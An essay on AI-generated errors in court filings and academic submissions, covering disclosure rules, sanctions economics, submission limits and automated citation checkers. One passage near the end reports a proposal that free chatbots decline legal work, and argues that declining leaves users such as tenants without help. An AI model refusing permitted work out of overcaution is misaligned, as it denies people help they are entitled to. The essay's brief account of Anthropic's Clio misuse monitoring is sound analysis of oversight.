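Anthropic's Clio system, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, sorts conversations into categories that nobody chose in advance. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few users. On invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also found a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and only the pattern across accounts revealed the network.

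The same method should work when one campaign sends a model 5,000 slightly reworded requests for public comments. The agency might see 5,000 different texts, while the developer sees nearly identical instructions. This is the best reason to involve developers, but a campaign can avoid them by running an open model on its own computers.

References written without search would be just as easy to count, because the company's records show whether the model used its search tool. A developer could compare these references with a downloaded copy of Crossref, the main register of journal articles, and publish the share that have no match, without any employee reading a conversation. That share would still overstate the danger, because the company can't see whether the user checked the references or even filed the document, which may be a draft complaint written for a law student's homework.

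### The cost of watching

A developer that searched for court papers and patent applications would be collecting conversations that are among the most private people have with a chatbot. Someone drafting a complaint without a lawyer may describe an assault, a debt or their immigration status. An inventor may describe an unpatented invention.

Companies can also lose control of what they store. In May 2025 a federal court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. It later ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Someone suing an employer has good reason to worry about such a record and might stop asking for help they need.

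Publishing only totals avoids most of this, but it hides small settings. Suppose 35% of applicants use AI in a procedure like the one invented earlier, which receives 5,000 applications a year. A developer that studies one conversation in 1,000 will see about two of those applicants, and Clio would discard a group that small to protect the people in it. Developers are best placed to warn about the big courts and journals, which already get plenty of attention, and can say almost nothing about a small benefits office. The office's own staff could learn more by choosing 50 decided applications at random and phoning the people and organisations named in them.

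## Do disclosure rules, penalties and limits on submissions work?

Phoning people and auditing files take staff time, so most institutions would rather have submitters do the checking. They ask people to declare AI use or vouch for their sources, punish those they catch breaking the rules, and limit how much each person can submit.

### Declaring AI use

A disclosure rule requires the signer to state whether AI helped to write a submission, so that readers know which submissions to check more closely. The rule depends on honest answers, which most people who use AI don't give.

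In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu studied 5,114 journals. About 70% had a policy on AI, usually a disclosure requirement. AI-style writing spread just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. In the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, they found 76 that disclosed AI use. Many of the others were written without AI, but even if only one paper in ten used it, about 1% of those papers would have disclosed it.

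Asking authors directly whether they used AI helps a little. When BMJ Group's journals added the question to their submission form in 2024, about 6% of authors reported using AI, still far below what researchers admit in surveys. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to declare AI use. It ran the AI detector Pangram on its 2024 submissions and found probable AI text in 23% of abstracts, but fewer than a quarter of authors had declared any, *Nature* reported in 2025. After the association banned reviewers from using chatbots in late 2023, AI text in reviews fell by half, then more than doubled within months.

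People have a good reason not to disclose that they used AI. In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who didn't. Authors who follow a disclosure rule therefore lose some trust, which authors who break it avoid unless they are caught. Catching them takes either a trap like ICML's or a detector, which produces false alarms.

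Even if everyone complied with disclosure rules, readers wouldn't learn much from the declarations. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms already used generative AI at work. If most submissions carried the same declaration, it wouldn't help a clerk decide which ones to check.

### Vouching for the sources

Several Florida circuit courts had ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify that their papers were accurate, under requirements that varied by court. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court barred these local requirements in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). It replaced them with one sentence in the statewide rule on signatures, under which anyone who files a document represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and also applies to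 people without lawyers. A judge can reprimand a signer who breaks it, strike the document, order costs or dismiss the case.

The rule already required signers to vouch for a document's grounds "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the new sentence has no such qualifier. A lawyer who checks carefully but misses a fake case therefore still breaks the rule, although the judge doesn't have to punish anyone.

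The Fifth Circuit considered and then dropped a rule requiring filers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Thirteen people sent comments, and many thought existing rules already required accuracy, according to Elrod (2026) in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Critics also feared that the rule would discourage useful AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). An article in Texas Lawbook predicted "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about the certificate itself, which could include whether a grammar checker counts as AI. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the Fifth Circuit instead warned that "I used AI" would not be an excuse.

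The two courts disagree less than this suggests. Both hold the signer responsible for the text, whoever or whatever wrote it, and neither requires filers in general to declare AI use. Florida's sentence also avoids most of the objections to the Fifth Circuit's proposal, because it concerns the citations and not the software. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), there are similar proposals in other states. Texas has proposed that signers vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated, and California's bar has proposed a duty to verify that cited authorities exist.

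Nobody seems to have measured whether such promises change what people file. Elrod, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, wrote in February 2026 that the problem was "getting worse—not better", but false citations were multiplying in other courts too. In a year or so, Florida's rule will allow a fairer test, which is to compare Florida's share of the state-court decisions in Charlotin's database before and after June 2026 with the shares of states that did not change their rules.

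Research on honesty pledges is not encouraging. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. Its authors failed to replicate the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because one of its experiments used fabricated data, which peer reviewers had not noticed.

A certificate probably helps more with holding someone responsible for an error than with preventing it. Someone who has signed a specific statement that every case exists can't easily claim they didn't know they had to check. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, used certification more narrowly, without adding work for other filers. It ordered one law firm that it had caught citing fake cases to certify its AI use and citation checks for two years.

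### When skipping the check pays

A penalty is meant to make carelessness expensive. A signer who thinks only about money will check a submission if

*π* × *F* > *c*

where *π* is the chance of being caught with an error, *F* is the penalty and *c* is the cost of checking.

Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, and the median was $3,000. Checking a hypothetical brief that cites 20 cases would take three hours, or $900 at $300 an hour, if a lawyer needs nine minutes to find each case and read the relevant part. If one AI draft in ten contains a false citation and someone notices half of these, a lawyer who doesn't check has a 5% chance of being caught. At the median of $3,000, the expected penalty is $150, a sixth of what the lawyer saves by not checking.

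Even that overstates the expected penalty, because most of the lawyers in the database didn't have to pay anything. If only 158 in 587 have to pay, it falls to about $40.

Cheaper checks change the result. The table uses the same brief and, generously, treats each check as if it removed the whole risk.

| Check | Cost | Chance of being caught that makes it worthwhile, at $3,000 | Penalty that makes it worthwhile, at 5% |
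|---|---|---|---|
| Read the relevant part of every case | $900 | 30% | $18,000 |
| Look up whether every case exists, at 3 minutes each | $300 | 10% | $6,000 |
| Run citation software and follow up its warnings, 10 minutes in all | $50 | 1.7% | $1,000 |

A typical fine therefore gives lawyers a reason to run a quick search for invented cases, but not to read the real ones. This may partly explain why, as Elrod observes, the errors are now often false quotations and misstatements attributed to real cases. In a California appeal listed in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), 21 of the 23 quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cited cases existed.

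Oregon's courts impose fines of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation. The Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a federal judge in Oregon who applied the same formula to briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and invented quotations attributed to eight real sources, for a total of $15,500. The formula sets the higher fine for fake quotations, which are harder to spot, but courts can impose either fine only if somebody finds the error.

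Lawyers can lose more than the fine. In the Oregon case, the judge added $94,704 in the other side's legal fees and dismissed the claims for good. A lawyer might also lose the client, face discipline by the state bar and appear in the news. If all this came to $50,000, a 5% chance of being caught would mean an expected loss of $2,500, and reading the cases would clearly be worthwhile.

Some lawyers skip the check anyway, probably because they never do this calculation. A lawyer who trusts the tool thinks an error is very unlikely, so even a huge penalty does little to deter them. Some carry on after a court has punished them. In June 2025, a Texas court sanctioned Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, for acting recklessly in another case. She assured that court that her firm had strengthened its standards of diligence, but within months she filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations.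 In Colorado, a lawyer fined in 2025 over nearly thirty defective citations miscited a case the next year and had to pay again.

### Making it likelier that someone notices

Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment, as Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review. Courts can't do much to increase the penalty for someone who has no money, but they can make errors more likely to be caught by giving opponents a reason to look for them.

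Some judges now make lawyers who file fake citations pay the other side's cost of finding them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the lawyers who found their fake citations. In the California appeal, the court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the opponents their fees, partly because they hadn't noticed the fabrications, according to the ABA Journal. Opponents may therefore need to find the fabrications themselves to recover their fees.

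These payments don't help where there is no opponent, and opponents catch errors less reliably than they should. The Ninth Circuit's immigration case reached oral argument without the government's lawyers flagging two nonexistent cases. In a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides cited hallucinated cases. The judge barred two of the lawyers from the district for two years and removed two others from the case.

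Rodriguez wants to change Rule 11, the federal rule under which judges punish false filings. A lawyer caught citing a fake case can avoid a fine by withdrawing the filing, because an opponent who asks for Rule 11 sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to do so. This cuts *F* to zero in the cases where checking has found the error. Rodriguez would remove this safe harbour for hallucinations and make it easier for judges to compensate the victims. The proposal would raise both the penalty and the opponent's reward, but opponents might then look for trivial misquotations to bargain with.

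### Why denying it costs more

The harshest penalties have gone to lawyers who hid what happened. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), unlicensed law graduates at an immigration firm wrote the legal arguments, and no lawyer read the cases they cited. While preparing for oral argument, one of the lawyers, William Rounds, found that two of the cases were fake. The firm told the court that they were typographical errors and offered as replacements real cases with similar names, which didn't support the argument either. At the hearing Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was "possible". The court fined Rounds and the managing lawyer $2,500 each and suspended both from practising before it for six months. The clients, who were seeking asylum, still won their appeal.

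The judges said a lawyer who signs and files a false document breaks the rules however it was produced, so they weren't punishing the use of AI. They said the penalty was severe because of the "repeated failure of candor". Elrod likewise wrote that Hersh, whom the court fined $2,500, would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

Punishing the lie more than the mistake is reasonable. A lie establishes intent, which the document alone can't do. It also wastes the court's time. In *Fletcher*, the judges searched four legal databases for the "publicly available" summaries that Hersh blamed. And an honest account of the cause can help uncover other errors. The Ninth Circuit found five more citations to nonexistent cases in the immigration firm's other briefs, and a lawyer who had admitted the cause at once would have had to check those too.

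There is also an economic argument for lenience towards people who confess. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that people who report their own offences should pay slightly less than they would lose on average by keeping quiet. The authorities then learn of offences they would have missed, without weakening the incentive to behave well. This works only if people confess before anyone else notices. The immigration lawyers had that chance, because they found the fake cases themselves. Hersh would have got a discount for admitting errors that the court had already listed. Discounts like that lower the expected penalty for filing without checking and owning up if caught.

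There is reasonably good evidence that candour helps. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and found that those who promptly admitted the problem faced serious consequences much less often. This may be partly because small errors are easier to admit than large ones, and nearly every high-stakes error in the sample led to serious consequences. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but spared the one who took responsibility for a brief he had received at the last minute.

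Denying AI use can sometimes help a lawyer, although the Ninth Circuit says there is "no upside" to it. In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit did no more than publicly admonish a lawyer who had cited three nonexistent cases and denied using AI, and it didn't decide whether the denial was true. Lawyers who persuade a judge that they made a "typographical error" also don't appear in lists of AI cases.

### More penalties, and more cases

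Courts have increased their harshest penalties for AI errors, but cases have continued. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati fined two lawyers $15,000 each in March 2026 and wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Eugene Volokh, a law professor, thinks many courts have taken substantial steps to punish offenders, according to ABA Journal's *Sanctions ramping up in cases involving AI hallucinations*.

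Figures from Charlotin's database suggest one reason. Langham (2026) reports them in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for Maryland's state bar association. The figures cover everyone caught in the United States, with or without a lawyer.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 524 | 668 |
| Ended in a monetary sanction | 97 (18.5%) | 58 (8.7%) |
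| Led to a disciplinary referral | 59 (11.3%) | 21 (3.1%) |

The share of cases that ended in a monetary sanction roughly halved, though Langham reads these numbers as a crackdown. At the pace so far, 2026 would end with about 100 monetary sanctions, about as many as in 2025, for more than twice as many cases. Self-represented litigants, whom judges treat more gently, made up about 60% of the cases in both years, so they don't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties. If few do, the chance of a monetary sanction has fallen while the worst penalties have grown, the opposite of what research on deterrence supports.

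Many people, such as tenants who ask a chatbot for help with one lawsuit, also never hear about the lawyers who were fined. The tools haven't reliably solved the problem for these users either. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT's default model on 92 drafting requests. The share of invented or mismatched case citations fell from about 25% in the oldest models to 1.2% in a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.6% in GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document.

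None of this proves that penalties failed. If lawyers used AI for three times as many briefs and the number of cases doubled, each AI-assisted brief became a third less likely to lead to a case. The fines may also already be part of the reason Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that Congress make the federal courts report every AI-related sanction. That would help, but knowing how many briefs people draft with AI would help more.

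### Limits and harder proof

A per-person cap like the NIH limit does little when the growth comes from more people submitting, even though it seems the most direct way to protect an office with fixed staff. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, limited authors to 25 papers each for its 2025 meeting, and submissions still rose by 13%.

For its 2027 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it adopted these rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for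 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026.

The rules didn't prevent the surge in submissions, though nobody knows how many papers would have come without them. It is too early to judge the rules' effect on quality.

The video requirement is the most promising of the three rules. A requirement separates good submissions from bad ones only if it is easier for careful people to meet than for careless ones. Someone who understands a proof can explain it in an hour, while someone who doesn't may need weeks to learn it. A submission fee is the same for both. AI could also write the script for a video, so the requirement will work best if reviewers can ask questions.

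Other institutions have tried different hurdles, with mixed results. *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping* (2026) lists a number of them, including these three:

- **arXiv.** In October 2025 the preprint server stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because hundreds of reviews were arriving every month. In January 2026 it also made it harder for newcomers to qualify to post at all. There doesn't seem to be a published count of what this did to volume or quality. It passes much of the checking to peer reviewers, who miss a good deal themselves.
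- **Clarkesworld.** The science fiction magazine closed to submissions on 20 February 2023, after receiving about 500 machine-written stories that month alongside 700 human ones. It reopened within weeks and said that it could tell them apart. It doesn't publish the method, so outsiders can't know how many human writers it turns away by mistake.
- **curl.** This free software, which a vast number of devices use to transfer data, had paid people since 2019 for finding security flaws. By 2025 fewer than one report in twenty was genuine, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026. That spring Stenberg wrote that the junk had stopped and that the share of genuine reports was back at its old level. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, most of them written with AI help.

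The curl case is the most informative because curl's developers check every report and know how many are real. Ending the payments removed the incentive to send junk, though better AI models probably also improved the reports. The developers still had more work than before, and good reports need careful reading.

### Who pays for the hurdles

All of these measures also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The best-known argument for keeping access open is in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. The essay argues that rich and powerful people have always been able to hire someone to write for them, so it is good if AI gives everyone the same help. Well-funded scientists paid editors, and wealthy job seekers paid people to polish their applications. Its only objection is to AI that makes fraud easier, for example when a lobbyist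 sends hundreds of letters under other people's names.

This is a strong objection to disclosure rules and bans, which treat a researcher who uses a chatbot to correct her English much like someone who uses it to invent a study. It is much weaker against a rule like Florida's, which lets people use any help they like as long as the cases they cite are real. The essay is also less useful on the volume of submissions. It admits that institutions can't cope with the extra letters and applications, and suggests they use AI tools to help.

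Restricting who can submit hurts newcomers most, because they have a harder time than well-known researchers finding someone to vouch for a first paper in a new field. The gatekeeping essay warns of a future in which strangers' work counts for nothing unless an insider vouches for it, though it predicts that any tightening will be temporary. The software project tldraw, which the essay lists, has stopped accepting outside contributions. This shuts out careful beginners with useful fixes along with people who paste in a chatbot's code.

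People without lawyers face a similar problem with certification. Florida's rule requires them to make the same promise as a lawyer who subscribes to Westlaw. They can look up many cases for free on CourtListener or Google Scholar, but some decisions are cited only by a Westlaw number, and a person without a subscription may have no way to open the decision or confirm a quotation from it. The penalties can also be worse for them, since a dismissal may end their only chance to get unpaid wages or keep a home.

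*Who Checks the Citations?* recommends better public access to court decisions and guidance on AI for people who represent themselves. Florida's order expressly lets judges warn filers about inaccurate citations, and a court could put that warning on the filing form, next to a link to a free database. A filer who still gets a citation wrong could have a week to correct it before facing a penalty, at least the first time.

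## How much checking can machines do?

A filer can use a free database to check whether a case exists, but can still misquote a real case or get its meaning backwards. Fully checking a cited source takes six steps, and software handles some of them far better than others.

| Check | What software needs | What software can do now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The source exists | A complete catalogue of papers or cases | Finds nearly all invented sources, but also flags real ones that the catalogue lacks |
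| 2. Its details match | Accurate records of authors, dates and identifiers | Finds most mismatches, along with many harmless variants |
| 3. The quotation appears in it | The full text, with page numbers | Finds nearly all misquotations when it has the text |
| 4. It supports the claim | The full text, and a language model to compare it with the claim | Finds most planted distortions, with many false alarms |
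| 5. The underlying data are real | Deposited data, and records from whoever collected them | Reruns the analysis and spots copied or odd-looking data, but can't tell whether a patient existed |
| 6. The conclusion follows | A formal proof, or the calculation as code | Settles the matter in formal mathematics; elsewhere, gives a useful second opinion |

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim needs more than a real citation to be reliable. The cited decision must also come from the right jurisdiction and suit the stage the case has reached. A word-for-word quotation from an overruled decision will pass checks 1 to 3 and still mislead the judge.

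### The Princeton experiment

*Who Checks the Citations?*, by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson of Princeton, is the most detailed test of automatic citation checking for courts. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 summaries that older language models had written about court decisions, and only 42 of those summaries were accurate. Of the 4,499 citations in the test, 1,107 were faulty.

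The errors came in five types that the researchers had seen in real filings: a case that doesn't exist, a citation that belongs to a different case, a wrong page number, a quotation with a word or two changed, and a misstatement of what the court decided. The models could search the web and CourtListener, the free database of American court opinions, and take up to 30 steps per excerpt.

| System | Errors found | Flags that were right |
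|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

In the first version of *Who Checks the Citations?*, from May 2026, GPT-5 with search found every invented case, 97% of the mismatched names, 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated decisions. It found only about half of the wrong page numbers, mostly because many free copies of court opinions leave out the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers.

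The false alarms are a bigger problem. If the excerpts in the final test resembled the rest, GPT-5 raised about one false alarm for every three or four citations. On a flawless brief with 20 citations, a clerk could expect roughly six false alarms from GPT-5 and one from Claude Code.

Gaps in the database cause many false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't find, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these as false. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two-thirds. A court that relied on such a tool would therefore question some people who had correctly cited obscure cases.

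Some of the misses look easy to fix. Among those the researchers examined, 37% happened because GPT-5 ran out of steps, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Newer models will probably do better. But real briefs are much longer than the excerpts (the longest brief collected had over 1,000 citations), and the Princeton researchers call the benchmark a lower bound on the difficulty.

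They conclude that these systems are already useful for flagging errors in drafts and helping law clerks screen filings, but that reliability problems remain. The old human mistakes that the software found included a citation to volume 216 of a law report for a case in volume 276.

Better access to court decisions would help both people and software check citations. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write that Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage since 2001, but it doesn't allow automated agents to use it. They also mention a joint project by Stanford and Los Angeles County that screens default judgments for defects. Default judgments are a sensible place to start because those cases have no opponent to do the checking.

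### Reference checkers and false alarms

Checking scientific references should be easier, since the main catalogues of papers are free. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. The researchers had checked the references by hand and found 33 bad and 71 genuine.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
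|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the bad references. It runs offline and takes seconds on an ordinary laptop, according to Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*. The error rates come from only three documents, and a tool might do much better on papers in the format it was built for.

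Another tool flagged 94 of the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations described earlier, according to *Hallucination Detector* (2026). The test included no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100, and the result can't show how often the tool raises false alarms.

Many false alarms start when software misreads a PDF, as in the audit of survey papers that İlter corrected. İlter was able to trace 731 of the flagged citations, and none was fabricated. Publishers' records also contain mistakes. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's record. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the record was wrong.

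Even a far better checker would flag a lot of honest people. Suppose it wrongly flags only 1% of genuine references, and a paper has 40. The chance that an honest paper gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one paper in three. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would be about one in 25.

Now suppose a conference receives 1,000 such papers, and 26 of them contain a fabricated reference, which is about the 2025 share at the language technology conferences described earlier. The checker flags about 322 honest papers along with the 26, so only one flagged paper in 13 contains a fabricated reference. Rejecting flagged papers automatically would be very unfair, but the checker saves a lot of time if a person reviews each flag. Looking up all 40,000 references at three minutes each would take 2,000 hours, while looking up the 400 or so flagged ones would take about 20.

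Conferences use checkers roughly this way. GPTZero scanned 300 papers submitted to ICLR, the AI conference, and flagged 90, of which its staff confirmed 50. So it flagged about 40 of the other 250 papers, or 16%. If each paper had 40 references, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.4% per reference, much lower than the free tools' rate.

ACL ran an automated check on the final versions of papers it had accepted for 2026, and senior committee members reviewed every flag. They confirmed that more than 100 papers cited nonexistent works and rejected all of those papers.

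EMNLP now has GPTZero screen every reference, and committee members examine the ones it flags. A single "unverifiable" reference can get a paper rejected and bar all its authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027. That penalty would be too harsh for a reference that is merely hard to find. İlter reviewed 326 doubtful references by hand and found that 19 were real works missing from the databases searched.

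Human reviewers also have to read the entry. Nine of the 13 fabrications in İlter's sample mixed details from real papers, and an automated comparison of author names flagged only two of those nine.

### Checking before anyone submits

An author who runs a checker before submitting can deal with a false alarm in minutes, without having to answer an accusation. LawNext (2025) tried CiteCheck AI, a tool for lawyers, on the fake citations in *Mata*, and the tool identified all of them in about 50 seconds. It also caught the fake citations the reviewer had added to an old brief.

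The companies that build the models could prevent many errors earlier still. They could have the model search before it answers and link each claim to its source, so that the user can open the passage and do checks 3 and 4. Legal products often go further and restrict the search to their own databases, according to Vals AI (2025). But links help only people who open them. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose writer admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

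The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% mentioned earlier for such products date from 2025, and the tools Magesh and colleagues tested are now old. An earlier study found rates of at least 58% for general-purpose models. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 test on the current versions in 2026. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) says that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, and that each one is a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks.

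Newer evidence suggests that search has nearly ended one kind of error and only reduced others. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), researchers had recent models label medical text with codes from SNOMED, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts. When the models couldn't look codes up, between 11% and 19% of the codes they gave didn't exist. When they could, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each invented one. This agrees with the Thai law test described earlier. These figures cover only check 1, because a code can exist and still be the wrong one for the patient.

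*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examined whole answers from eight systems that retrieve legal texts before they write. Most hallucinations were single false claims in otherwise sound answers, but even the best systems sometimes made several false claims in one answer. At least one of the models used, GPT-4, is several years old. Questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written from a citizen's, so errors may be more common in answers to the people least able to notice them.

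Liu and colleagues at Princeton want developers to protect those people in particular by having free chatbots verify citations before showing them, decline legal work beyond their ability, or pass it to a stronger model. Declining may leave a tenant with a hearing tomorrow without any help. It also doesn't prevent all fabrication. Claude Opus 4.8 often declined in the biomedical test described earlier but still fabricated some references. Automatic lookup seems the better first step, because it is cheap and a user loses nothing when the chatbot deletes a case that doesn't exist.

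### Proofs that nobody has to trust

In one field, mathematics, software can do all the checking. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small program then tests whether every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. A proof with a false step fails, however fluent it is, so the reader doesn't need to trust the author, the author's university or the model.

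Machine checking has become important because AI agents now solve famous problems. They solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture", which says that a random network has no infinite connected cluster at the exact threshold above which one appears. Both results have formal proofs. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal expertise in mathematics, so a journal that relied on reputation would have had good reason to ignore them.

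Proof-checking software accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, so someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the theorem the author announced. But that statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

Calculations are the next best case. For *TheoPhysEval*, physicists contributed 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them for under $3 each on average. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected answers matched the model's.

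That is impressive evidence that a machine can catch what specialists miss. A journal could pay a few dollars to have an agent redo a paper's main calculation, which reviewers almost never do. But the experiment wasn't designed to test checking. The experts re-examined only the problems where they and the model disagreed, so an error that both made would have gone unnoticed. Each model also ran only once on each problem.

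The usefulness of these checks depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Suppose 5% of submitted calculations are wrong. If the model gets 98% right, as Astra did, its answer will differ from the author's in about 69 of every 1,000 submissions, and the author will be wrong in 50 of those. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper open-weight model in the same test, got 54% right. Its answer would differ from the author's in about 487 submissions, and the author would be wrong in only 50 of them, so an office using it would mostly question people who had made no mistake.

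### Where software runs out

If a researcher deposits data and code, software can rerun the analysis and confirm that the published numbers follow from the file, but it can't show that the experiment took place. It can also screen the file for odd patterns like those that exposed the eye trial GPT-4 invented, at least until forgers start screening their own data first. Instrument logs and hospital records are harder to fake because they come from machines and people the author doesn't control, but somebody has to ask for them and occasionally visit the site.

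Checkers can also share the drafting model's blind spots, so a court that uses a language model for check 4 may miss the distortions that another language model produced.

People will also adjust their text to pass the checks. If reference checkers are free, anyone can keep revising until the checker finds nothing. That is good when the writer removes an invented source along with the claim that depended on it, but bad when the writer keeps the claim and attaches the nearest real source. The immigration lawyers before the Ninth Circuit did this when they replaced two fake cases with real ones that had similar names.

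Suppose a court receives 100 false citations, 80 to invented cases and 20 to real cases that don't support the point. If the court checks only whether the cases exist, it catches 80. If every filer runs the same check first and replaces the invented cases with real but irrelevant ones, the court catches none. A clerk then has to read all 100 cases to find the errors, at perhaps nine minutes each instead of three.

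If a court publishes exactly which check it runs, some filers may rework weak claims to pass it, though many will drop them instead. The court should expect the remaining errors to be ones the check can't find. It is harder for filers to prepare for a court that reads a few randomly chosen citations in full.
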